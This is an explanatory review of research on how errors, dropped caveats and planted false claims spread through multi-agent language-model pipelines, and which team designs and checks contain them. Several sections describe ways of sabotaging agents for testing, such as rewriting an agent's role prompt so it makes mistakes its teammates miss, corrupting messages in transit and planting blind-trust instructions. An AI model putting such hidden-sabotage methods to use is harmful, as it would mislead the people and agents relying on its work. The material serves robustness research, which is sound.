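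| 1. A former employee says the borrower probably owes its suppliers another 40 million, which is missing from the accounts, if the disputed March invoices are valid. | Nobody at the bank has seen the invoices | Partly. The dispute is still visible, so a reader might ask for them. |
| 2. According to a former employee, the borrower probably owes its suppliers another 40 million, which is missing from the accounts. | The condition | Not the dispute, but "probably" and the single source invite a check. |
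| 3. The borrower reportedly owes its suppliers another 40 million, which is missing from the accounts. | "Probably", and who said it | Barely. There is a source somewhere, but it could be an auditor. |
| 4. The borrower owes its suppliers another 40 million, which is missing from the accounts. | The last sign of doubt | No. |

The calculator now adds 40 million to the recorded liabilities and gets 7.3, the same ratio as when the gatherer misread the balance sheet, and the writer reports a breach. Checking the accounts won't expose the problem, because the claim already includes a reason for the debt being missing from them. The full loss is visible only when the final version is compared with the original note, since comparing each version with the one before it would show only a small omission that could pass as ordinary shortening.

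### Keeping the doubt attached

The most direct remedy is to send the original along with every summary. If each agent works from the original, its text is one rewrite away from the source instead of four. This could help a lot in the radiology chains, where Haiku had inflated twice as many sentences after five paraphrases as after one. It would probably help less with scientific findings, where most of the damage came in the first rewrite. Both are inferences, because Belem and colleagues didn't test chains in which every agent could see the source. Laban and colleagues found that larger documents and irrelevant files made their models' errors worse, so it may be better to attach the relevant passage than the whole file.

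Agents can also quote their evidence, which keeps the original wording and lets ordinary code confirm that the words appear in the source. But an agent could quote "owes its suppliers another 40 million" from the bank's note, and the check would pass with every caveat missing. Quoting whole sentences would keep the "probably" and the condition, but would still omit the fact, given in the next sentence, that nobody has seen the invoices. A reader who follows a reference to the exact place in the source can find the rest.

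The third option is to give confidence its own field, so that it isn't lost if a model drops a word like "probably" when rewriting the message. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes systems in which agents attach a confidence estimate to each contribution and receivers weight the contribution accordingly. Other systems tie the estimate to a particular item in a structured record. A single score for the whole note would leave unclear whether the doubt concerned the amount, the invoices or the witness.

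The field also has to hold the right probability. Suppose the claim has a 60% chance of being true and the next agent is 99% sure that it copied the claim correctly. If that agent replaces the 60% with 99%, the original doubt is lost again. The chance that the claim is both true and correctly copied is about 59% (0.60 × 0.99). *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) automates this kind of calculation by estimating the chance of error in each output from the earlier outputs it used, without rerunning the whole system.

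The next agent can't decide what to do from an uncertainty score alone, even a correct one. Shi and colleagues argue that a single score leaves out the reason for the doubt, and that different reasons call for different responses, such as a new search or a question to the user. They propose passing on part of the first model's internal state. In their test, this predicted the model's uncertainty better than a score or a written explanation did. However, they tested only one very small model (Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters) and measured uncertainty by how much its repeated answers varied, not how often they were wrong. The method also requires access to the models' internals and some compatibility between the models.

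A plain list of open questions is easier to implement. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a hand-off record for a coding task with separate fields for the claim, the location of the evidence and any open questions. For the bank, the record would contain the 40 million, the name of the source, the sentence about the invoices, and the question of whether they are valid. If the calculator reads only the amount, it will still report 7.3. It has to read the open question too, so that it can give the writer two ratios, 4.0 without the disputed debt and 7.3 with it, and the bank will know that the verdict depends on whether the invoices are valid.

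## A false fact at the first stage of a pipeline

Retelling can damage a message that started out correct. If the message is wrong from the start, later agents may repeat the error, build on it or remove it. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what usually happens. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted false figures at the first stage of a pipeline and found them harder to detect at later stages. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi and colleagues found that errors shrank from one agent to the next. (A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.)

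### From a revenue figure to a recommendation

An error can change form as it moves through a pipeline. Suppose a bank raises a borrower's credit limit only if revenue has grown by at least 10%. Revenue was 200 million last year and 210 million this year, so it grew by 5% and the limit should not change. But the gatherer misreads this year's figure as 240 million. The calculator then computes 20% growth, and the writer recommends a higher limit.

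| Stage | What the text says | A check that could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw figure | Revenue was 240 million. | Look up this year's revenue in the accounts. |
| Derived figure | Revenue grew by 20%. | Look up both years and recalculate. |
| Narrative | Sales have grown strongly. | Find out what growth rate "strongly" refers to, then recalculate it from the accounts. |
| Recommendation | Raise the limit. | Redo the analysis from the accounts and apply the 10% rule. |

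The revenue figure is 14% too high, but the growth rate is four times the true one, because growth depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Every check in the table requires the accounts, because a reviewer with only the report would find nothing wrong: 240 million is 20% more than 200 million. Later checks also require repeating more of the work. A few lines of code can compare two revenue figures, but checking "strongly" requires interpreting the sentence first.

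### Following 346 planted figures

Singh and Pawar built a pipeline much like this one. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced a short report, and a reviewer checked it for internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher read only the previous agent's text. They tested the pipeline on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about real filings with known answers. After the researcher finished, a program changed two or three numbers in its output for each question, 346 in total. The program shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

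Two detectors then examined the output of every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct answers and supporting evidence.

| Output checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the number matcher | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
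| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop in detection came when the analyst turned raw figures into derived ones. The reviewer made almost no difference. By the end, neither detector caught 23.7% of the errors, a final state Singh and Pawar call "invisible". However, their experiment doesn't separate hidden errors from errors that are no longer in the text. If the writer leaves out a wrong number, it still counts as undetected. There is also no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, so its 72% detection rate could partly reflect flagging many figures.

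Other models scored between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5) on the researcher's output, and most were better at spotting wrong percentages than wrong dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar argue that there is a limit to what any model can catch without the source, because a wrong figure can be just as plausible as the right one. This is convincing for an error like 240 million instead of 210 million, but the limit depends on how large the planted errors are. They also project, but did not measure, that Qwen3.5 would catch only 60% to 65% of errors at the final stage.

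### Gates between the stages

The proposed remedy is a gate after each of the first three agents. The gate compares the numbers with reference values, marks any wrong ones and sends the next agent an instruction to use the corrected figures. Singh and Pawar tested the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The planted errors survived in the final report 60.7% of the time with no checks, 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with the three gates. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 18.6% without checks to 68.6% with gates.

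They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The comparison can't show this, because the end check could detect errors but not correct them, so it was bound to leave the survival rate almost unchanged. A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for revision. This might work quite well, since the number matcher in the first experiment still caught 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output.

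Singh and Pawar also calculate the probability that an error escapes each gate by subtracting the gate's detection rate from 100%. The results are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplied together, they predict that 10.6% of errors will survive all three gates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

Each detection rate is a share of all 346 errors, including those that had already disappeared, so an error that the first gate removed still counts as an escape at the third.

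| Output of | Errors present, no gates | Errors present, with gates | Errors flagged by the next gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% | (no gate) |

If the gates flagged only errors that were still present, they caught about 78%, 74% and 43% of them. Detection gets worse, especially once the figures are part of a narrative, but much less than the published escape rates imply.

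The gates also tended to miss the same errors. The first gate missed 85, and the other two caught only 5 of those. As a result, 23.1% of errors got past all three gates, more than twice the 10.6% that the multiplication predicts.

The first gate flagged most of the errors, but 70.2% of all errors were still in the analyst's output afterward. The biggest fall, to 24.6%, came after the second gate, possibly because agents needed a second warning before they dropped a wrong number. Singh and Pawar recommend putting resources into the first gate before the later ones, but no run used the first gate alone, so we don't know how well it would work without the others.

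Catching an error didn't always restore the right figure either. In 87 of 266 caught cases, the wrong number disappeared and left a gap in the report instead of the correct one. The average quality rating was 3.93 out of 5 with gates and 4.44 with the end check. That rating measured only internal consistency, so a coherent report built on a false figure could still score well.

### Five hundred chains with falling scores

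Jamshidi and colleagues gave GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B questions on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and black holes. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three. Each agent after the first saw the original question and all the earlier answers.

An answer's hallucination score is the average of its claims' scores, and each claim's score has two parts. The first comes from comparing the claim with a reference knowledge base. For the second, a language model estimates how likely the claim is to fall into each of five categories: correct, unsupported inference, fabrication, contradiction, or inconsistent with its context. The error categories get more weight than the correct one.

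In three-agent chains, the score fell by 0.15 and factual accuracy dropped slightly. In two-agent chains, the score fell by only 0.07, from 0.413 to 0.345.

Jamshidi and colleagues also matched each claim to the most similar one in the next agent's answer. They classified 35.2% of these transitions as correcting an error, 19.4% as weakening it, 21.3% as preserving it and 7.3% as making it worse. In another 11.4%, the claim disappeared. Corrections were more common between the second and third agents (38.6%) than between the first and second (31.8%).

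The paper describes further tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but reports no separate results for them. The evidence for damping therefore comes from short chains and errors that the models made on their own.

GPT-5.3's average score across the whole study is identical to the average for first agents, and LLaMA's is identical to the average for third agents, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA always third. Some of the fall in the main comparison could therefore reflect the change to a model whose answers score lower.

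A separate test of all six possible model orders helps distinguish the two effects. Chains that ended with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, compared with 0.326 and 0.338 for those that ended with GPT-5.3, where lower is better. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.42 when it went first, so its answers scored better when it could read earlier ones. But that improvement is only a little over half of the 0.15 fall in the main result.

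### Why the results differ

Some errors disappeared in both studies. Without any gates, the share of planted errors in Singh and Pawar's pipeline fell from 96.8% to 60.7%, so the last value was 0.63 times the first. This is almost the same as the amplification factor of 0.64 in the three-agent chains, but the two numbers measure different things, so the match is probably a coincidence.

An error can disappear from the text without being corrected. Singh and Pawar appear to count an error as present only if the planted number is there, so a report that dropped "240 million" but kept "sales have grown strongly" would count as free of the error. An agent can also lower the score used by Jamshidi and colleagues by replacing a specific false claim with a vague one. They acknowledge that their agents removed some valid detail, which fits the slight fall in accuracy. Their results don't show how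 much of the damping was real correction.

Access to the original material is a more promising explanation for the remaining difference. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents could reread the question and every earlier answer, while the analyst, writer and reviewer in the financial pipeline had only the previous agent's text. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three agents in a row judged the same official evidence, and the first also read comments that pushed its judgement in one direction. The comments shifted the first agent's judgement by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. The shift shrank along the chain even when all three agents were copies of one model. However, the agents could see the official evidence in every version of the experiment, so we can't tell from it whether the evidence caused the decline.

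*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) shows that one early error can make most later steps wrong when the source is gone. A model kept a running ledger in a memory that it compressed after every step, and the experimenters planted one wrong subtotal at the start. In the longest chains, about 7 of 8 later steps were wrong. The same chains without the planted error had no wrong steps, so repeated compression alone didn't cause the errors. Putting the source first in the memory delayed the errors but didn't prevent them, because the memory had limited space.

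An agent may fail to correct an error even when it has the evidence to do so. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested agents that had enough evidence to answer correctly but also received a wrong answer from another agent. Some cited the correct evidence in their reasoning but still adopted the wrong answer.

What the models already know probably matters too. A model can recognize a false claim about photosynthesis from its training, but it is much less likely to know a particular company's revenue. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested an extreme case with invented facts that no model could have learned. In each chain, a small Qwen model retold a brief of twelve facts six times, and a program replaced one person's name after the third retelling. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format. In unaltered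 copies of the same chains, the true name survived about as often (86% to 100%), so the model passed on whatever name it received.

The wrong name caused no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. Nothing else in the brief depended on the name, whereas a growth rate and a recommendation both depend on revenue. Zeng notes that an error could spread if other content depended on the wrong fact.

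The last difference is that Singh and Pawar planted their errors, while the errors in the 500 chains arose naturally. This probably doesn't explain why the planted ones lasted. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct an error more readily when it comes from outside than when it is in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% for this "blind spot" across fourteen open models. But in both chain studies, each later agent read another agent's text, so even the natural errors came from outside. If anything, an arbitrary change to a number should be easier to notice than a misconception that several models share.

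The most likely explanation is therefore that Jamshidi and colleagues' agents could check a claim against the earlier material or their own knowledge, while the agents in the financial pipeline usually could not. Rerunning the financial pipeline with the original filing available to every agent would test this.

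## One unreliable agent in teams of different shapes

An agent can correct another agent's error more easily if it has something to read besides that agent's output. In a chain, that output may be all it has, but other topologies can give it a second opinion or a copy of the original material. In 2024, Huang, Zhou and colleagues began testing how much this matters when one member of a team is unreliable. Their paper, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), describes the work as the first to compare team structures in this way.

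### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang and colleagues used two methods to make agents faulty. In AutoTransform, a language model reads the agent's profile (the prompt that sets its role), works out which mistakes other agents would miss, and rewrites the profile so that the agent keeps its job but makes those mistakes. AutoInject instead alters the agent's messages on their way to the next agent. By default, it puts errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message. AutoInject gives exact control over the number of errors, whereas an agent told to make hidden mistakes sometimes makes none.

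The researchers applied both methods to six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with one faulty agent at a time. The four tasks were solving the HumanEval programming problems, answering 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translating 100 ambiguous sentences, and comparing 80 pairs of chatbot answers. Two of the systems, Self-collaboration and SPP, did only the programming.

| Structure | System (agents) | Faulty agent | Agent with the last word | Average drop |
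|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT (5) | Code engineer | Test engineer | 23.7 |
| Linear | Self-collaboration (3) | Coder | Tester | 23.7 |
| Flat | Camel (2) | Assistant | User | 10.5 |
| Flat | SPP (2 to 5) | Programmer | AI assistant | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | MAD (3) | Debater | Judge | 5.5 |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse (4) | Solver | Critic | 5.5 |

The drops are averages for each structure. In a linear system, messages travel one way. In a flat system, they travel both ways, as they do in Camel between the "user", which gives instructions, and the "assistant", which carries them out. A hierarchical system combines the two, as in MAD, where two debaters argue and a judge decides.

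The team shapes ranked in the same order for both models and both methods, but the sizes of the drops are less certain. Huang and colleagues give the drops as percentages in their abstract, but the figures appear to be points on a scale from 0 to 100. In their conclusion, they report drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods, which can't average to the reported 5.5%.

The task mattered about as much as the structure. Programming scores fell by 22.6 on average, arithmetic by 9.9, answer comparison by 5.4 and translation by 4.7. The linear and flat groups each included a system that did only programming, so the averages may favour the hierarchical group, depending on how the researchers weighted them. The mix of tasks can't explain the gap between linear and flat teams, because it was the same for both. But the six systems also differ in prompts, number of agents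 and amount of computation. Kim and colleagues controlled these more closely in their comparison of five designs.

Errors that were hard to notice did the most harm. Syntax errors did less harm than code that ran but did the wrong thing, such as a loop that started at 1 instead of 0. In one case, a bug was marked in a comment as already fixed, and comments like this could mislead all six systems.

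Obvious errors sometimes improved results. In one Camel run, AutoInject added a wrong line to a program that already contained a mistake. The user agent spotted the new error and asked for a correction, and the assistant fixed both errors. Injected errors also raised MAD's score on answer comparison by up to 12.1%, perhaps because they broke up debates in which copies of the same model had been repeating themselves.

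### A second version of the answer

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to what the top agent reads. In MAD, the judge reads two debaters' answers to the same question, so it still has one sound answer if the other debater is faulty. In MetaGPT, the test engineer receives only the code engineer's program. If this explanation is right, the second answer provides the protection, and a hierarchy without one should do no better than a chain.

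Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested a similar case by damaging, delaying or dropping messages between agents in three workflows built with AutoGen, a toolkit for agent teams. The hierarchical team had a supervisor and a single worker. In the sequential team, the worker sent evidence to a verifier, which passed it to a final decision-maker. The flat team was the same as the sequential one, except that the worker also sent its evidence directly to the decision-maker.

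The ranking was nearly the reverse of the earlier one. With a fault present, the flat team completed 53.0% of its tasks, the sequential team 3.3%, and the hierarchical team 3.2%. The extra link raised success by about 66 percentage points when the fault dropped the message carrying the evidence, but changed it by less than one point when the fault occurred before the worker had produced any evidence.

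In both studies, the team with a second route for the information did best, whether its designers called it hierarchical or flat. The 53.0% figure depends on the choice of faults. Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the handoff that the extra link bypasses, so a different mix would have given a much smaller advantage.

### A challenger and an inspector

Huang and colleagues also tried to make the weaker structures more resilient, using two methods. Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's profile to question the results it receives. Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it and corrects any errors. The table gives Self-collaboration's scores on the programming problems.

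| Remedy | No faulty agent | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The abstract claims a recovery of "up to 96.4%" of the errors made by faulty agents. The figure comes from the AutoTransform column, where the score fell by 32.9 points and the two remedies together restored 31.7 of them:

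(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) ≈ 0.964

It is therefore the share of lost performance that one system regained on one task. It doesn't count errors, so a team could regain its score without fixing harmless errors.

The Challenger's effect is surprisingly large for a change of prompt. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents often know enough to spot each other's mistakes, since they usually run on the same model, but stick to their assigned roles. Labels from ordinary runs in *MASIF* (2026) fit this explanation. When a step went wrong, the agent that took it corrected the error in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. An orchestrator intervened in 9.8%, and another ordinary agent repaired the damage in only 1.4%.

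Huang and colleagues tested two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 from 2022 and GPT-4o from 2024, and short programming problems no longer challenge the leading models. The structures may still compare the same way, but the sizes of the drops have probably changed. A newer model can also make a fault worse. On GPT-3.5, the two methods lowered scores by similar amounts (11.4 for AutoTransform and 12.1 for AutoInject). On GPT-4o, AutoTransform lowered them much more than AutoInject did (18.2 compared with 11.3), because the better model more reliably followed its instructions to make hidden mistakes.

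### Fifteen faults in three systems

Finding out which faults a team structure contains well requires testing more than one kind. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore defined fifteen kinds of fault in *MAS-FIRE* and injected each by one of three methods, without changing the systems' own code.

| Method | Faults |
|---|---|
| Change a prompt | Conflicting roles, blind trust in another agent, contradictory instructions, vague instructions |
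| Rewrite an output or its context in transit | Unworkable plan, missing critical information, hallucination, wrong tool, wrong values for a tool, badly formatted tool call, lost memory, overcompressed context |
| Reroute messages | Message returned to its sender, message repeated many times, message sent to unrelated agents |

A language model (GPT-5-mini) wrote the faults that had to sound plausible, such as hallucinations, and ordinary code produced mechanical ones, such as a missing bracket.

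The three systems differed in structure and task. In MetaGPT, agents with different roles wrote programs in a fixed sequence, and later agents could consult a pool of messages. Table-Critic answered questions about tables. One of its agents judged each answer and sent faulty ones back for criticism and revision. Camel's two agents shopped on a simulated website. For each fault, Jia and colleagues calculated a robustness score by dividing the number of tasks solved with the fault by the number solved without it.

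| Fault | More tolerant system | Less tolerant system |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan | Table-Critic, over 89% | MetaGPT, 44% to 56% |
| Missing critical information | MetaGPT, over 90% | Camel, about 67% |
| Conflicting roles | Table-Critic, 79% to 91% | MetaGPT, 24% to 32% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | Table-Critic, 17% to 41% | MetaGPT, under 14% |
| Blind trust | Table-Critic, 6% to 71% | MetaGPT and Camel, 0% |

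The ranges cover two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT and Table-Critic coped well with most faulty tool calls, since a failed call produces an error message and the system can retry. Only MetaGPT's design allowed the researchers to inject rerouted messages. It kept over 93% of its successes under this fault because its code filters out duplicate and irrelevant messages before any agent reads them.

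Jia and colleagues attribute these differences to the teams' structures. MetaGPT's message pool let agents look up what a damaged message had left out, and Table-Critic's loop gave it a chance to repair bad plans. They conclude that such loops neutralize over 40% of the faults that cause linear workflows to fail. But that figure seems to come from comparing Table-Critic answering table questions with MetaGPT writing programs, so the difference in tasks could account for part of it. Each task also ran only once per condition. Camel solved at most 38% of its tasks without any fault, and a system that unreliable will fail some of those tasks on a second attempt even without a fault, which would lower its robustness score.

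Bad instructions are also a different problem from a bad agent. If a request to sort by revenue has become "organize the data appropriately", no internal check can recover the sorting criterion. The best response would be to ask the user, but Jia and colleagues found agents that recognized the problem and had no way to ask.

### When a better model is worse

Stronger models gave some protection. When Jia and colleagues planted hallucinations in MetaGPT, GPT-5 kept 45% of its successes and DeepSeek-V3 kept 23%. With unworkable plans, they kept 56% and 44%. GPT-5 could compare a suspicious message with the original task in the message pool. In Camel, which has no such pool, the choice of model made little difference.

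The result reversed with blind trust. To create this fault in Table-Critic, the researchers told the judging agent to accept another agent's reasoning without checking it, then planted errors in that reasoning. GPT-5 kept only 6% of its successes because its judge followed the instruction and the revision loop rarely started. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and kept 71%. A system that relies on one agent to check reasoning can therefore lose that check through a single bad prompt, and a more obedient model makes this more likely.

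Zhou and colleagues found that when communication was damaged, changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the extra link rescued 19% to 27%. They compared three fairly small or inexpensive models, so this doesn't rule out larger gains from the best ones. But no model can recover a lost message by reasoning if it has no other way to get the information.

### Predicting spread from single agents

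Each result so far describes a team that someone built and then damaged. Yu and colleagues, whose comparison of shared and local errors appeared at the start, developed REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) to predict an error's spread from measurements of the individual agents.

REPA compares pairs of runs on the same question, one clean and one with a planted error. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs, from 0 to 1, with four separate scores for false facts, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance. These scores measure the size of a change, whereas the contagion model of Xie and colleagues measures the chance that an agent adopts a claim.

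From many such pairs, REPA estimates two maps for each agent. The input map, *A*, describes how the planted error and the changes in other agents' messages combine to change what this agent reads. The response map, *M*, describes how much of that change appears in what the agent writes:

change in input = *A* × (planted error, changes in upstream outputs)

change in output = *M* × change in input

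With four scores, both maps are matrices, so a false fact in an agent's input can lead to irrelevant content in its output. To predict a whole run, REPA starts with the size of the planted error and works through the agents in order. It feeds each predicted output into the next agent's input map, so it doesn't require any of the later messages.

This example uses invented numbers for two agents from the loan team and a single kind of error. A false figure changes the gatherer's input by 0.5. The gatherer's response map is 0.8, so its output changes by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The calculator reads the gatherer's note and its own copy of the accounts. Its input map gives the note a weight of 0.5 and the accounts 0.6, and its response map is 0.9.

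| Where the false figure is | Change in the calculator's input | Change in its output |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the gatherer's copy | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| In the copies both agents read | 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 |

Both rows have the same agents and error, but the final change is two and a half times as large when the calculator's own copy is also wrong.

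REPA treats larger teams the same way, multiplying the maps along each route from the error to the final answer and adding the products. The entries in the maps can't be negative, so an extra route for the error can't reduce the predicted change. A clean source can reduce it only by making the fitted weights smaller.

Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on new questions, using six team designs and three Qwen models. They ranked the test conditions by predicted and by measured spread, then compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, where 1 means an identical order. REPA scored 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83 on the three models. Direct matrix regression, which fits one matrix to map the planted error directly to the final output, scored 0.58, 0.46 and 0.36.

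REPA was much better at ranking than at predicting sizes. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, only slightly below the 0.25 to 0.26 of direct regression. The comparison also favours REPA because REPA distinguishes errors sent to one agent from errors sent to all of them, while the direct method pools both cases into a single matrix. The two cases have very different effects, so some of REPA's advantage may come from this information alone. Giving the direct method a separate matrix for each case would have made the comparison fairer.

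The measurements also have a weakness, because the model that scored the runs for this test could see notes about the planted error, though it was told not to treat them as evidence. In a later audit with a different scoring method, the chosen judge agreed well with two stronger models on false facts (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on hallucinations (0.60). Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this audit doesn't validate the earlier scores.

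They also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark with 150 questions in each of ten settings. Seven settings cover subjects such as DNA, the Roman Empire and blockchain, and three come from existing sets of questions that require several facts. REPA's rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. On photosynthesis, it ranked the conditions well (0.82) but misjudged the sizes by an average of 0.39. REPA may therefore be more useful for choosing between designs than for estimating how much damage an error will do.

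A related calculation can help find a faulty agent. If the calculator's work deteriorates by 0.5 and the gatherer's deterioration would account for 0.4 of that, only the remaining 0.1 is attributed to the calculator. When Yu and colleagues disabled an agent, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose work had changed the most. However, the disabled agent was always the first in the team, so always choosing the first agent would have been right every time.

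In a repair test with more varied faults, the researchers disabled either one or two agents in the middle of a team or the last agent, then let each method restore one agent's original prompt. Accuracy rose from about 17% to 31% when REPA chose the agent, close to the healthy team's 32%. But REPA needs a healthy run of the same question for comparison, which is rarely available when a deployed system fails.

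### An error at one agent or in the common input

The exposure experiment by Yu and colleagues is simpler than REPA and probably more useful to a designer. It used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. An error in the shared input (*common exposure*) lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, while an error at one agent (*localized exposure*) lowered it by only about 2 to 4.

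Common exposure was worse in every combination of model and design. The largest model, Qwen3.5-122B, was the most accurate without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points under common exposure.

The team's design also made a difference. On the oldest model, where the mesh lost 30 points, a team in which agents sent work back for revision lost only 6, falling from 34% to 28%. A mesh has the most links for comparing answers, but if every agent has read the same false fact, their agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct.

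Several of the worst results from the other studies fit this pattern. Jia and colleagues put contradictory and vague instructions in the user's request, which all the agents depended on. Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent did more harm when it gave the instructions. MetaGPT scored 26.8 on programming with a faulty code engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, whose requirements shape all later work. Camel scored 29.3 with a faulty assistant agent and 25.3 with a faulty user agent.

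Zhou and colleagues tested the limit of redundancy by corrupting the evidence on one or more routes, with and without a check that could reject bad evidence and request it again. They ran each condition 18 times.

| Routes with corrupted evidence | Sequential, no check | Sequential, with check | Flat, no check | Flat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First handoff | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
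| First handoff and repeat deliveries | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Every route | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The check and the extra link both worked perfectly as long as one clean route remained, and failed completely otherwise. The results were this stark partly because the setting was artificial, with each route either always sound or always corrupted.

The small loss under localized exposure may not apply to every pipeline, because the other agents in Yu and colleagues' experiment could still use correct material. In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, only the first agent read the filings, so its error passed into every later stage. A single faulty agent can therefore have the same effect as common exposure if the rest of the team has no other source. The gap between localized and common exposure was measured on question answering with one family of models,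 and a language model marked the answers. Nobody has yet measured it for teams that write software or use tools over many steps.

For the loan team, a second gatherer reading the same balance sheet would catch a misread row but not a misprint. To catch a misprint, it would have to read another document, such as the borrower's tax return. Zhou and colleagues saw the same difference when they corrupted evidence in tasks on a copy of the Reddit website. When agents went back to the site for a new reading, success rose from 33.3% to 77.8%, the same rate as in runs without a fault. Resending the corrupted evidence would have repeated the error.

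## One false claim planted in six agent frameworks

When agents work together over several rounds, one that ignores a false claim in the first round may read it again in the second, this time from two other agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues model this process much as epidemiologists model an infection. They also planted a single false claim in six widely used agent frameworks to see how far it would spread.

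### How adoption spreads in one round

The model tracks one claim using the adoption probability introduced earlier, *s*ᵢ(*t*), which is the chance that agent *i* asserts or relies on the claim at round *t*.

A matrix *A*, with a row and a column for each agent, records who reads whom. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 if it doesn't. If *j* has adopted the claim, *i* adopts it from *j* in that round with probability β. Since *j* has adopted it with probability *s*ⱼ, agent *i* picks it up from *j* with probability β*s*ⱼ and escapes with probability 1 − β*s*ⱼ. An agent with several sources has to escape each of them. If the sources act independently, the chance of escaping them all is a product, and the chance of new adoption is the rest:

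*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))

Agents can also drop the claim. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent does so in one round, whether because of a correction, an outside check or simple forgetting. An agent therefore has the claim in the next round if it had it and kept it, or if it didn't have it and picked it up:

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) *f*ᵢ(*t*)

Suppose the three agents on the loan team all read each other, and the gatherer has misread the liabilities as 440 million. With invented values of β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the gatherer keeps the error through the first round with probability 0.9, and the calculator and the writer each adopt it with probability 0.5.

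In the second round, the calculator can adopt the false claim from the gatherer or the writer. The probability that it doesn't adopt the claim from the gatherer is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the probability that it doesn't adopt it from the writer is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The probability that it adopts the claim from neither is 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.4125, so its chance of new adoption is 0.5875. The update rule then puts the probability that the calculator holds the claim after this round at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5875 ≈ 0.74.

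| After round | Gatherer | Calculator | Writer | Average, *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The gatherer's probability of holding the error would be 0.81 if it could recover but not pick the error up again. The other 0.04 is the probability that it drops the error and then picks it up again from another agent.

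### The condition for early growth

When very few agents have adopted the claim, the chances are so small that adding them gives almost the same result as the product. Nearly every agent is also still open to the claim, so the rule simplifies to

*s*(*t*+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*) *s*(*t*)

where *s* is now the list of all the agents' probabilities and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged.

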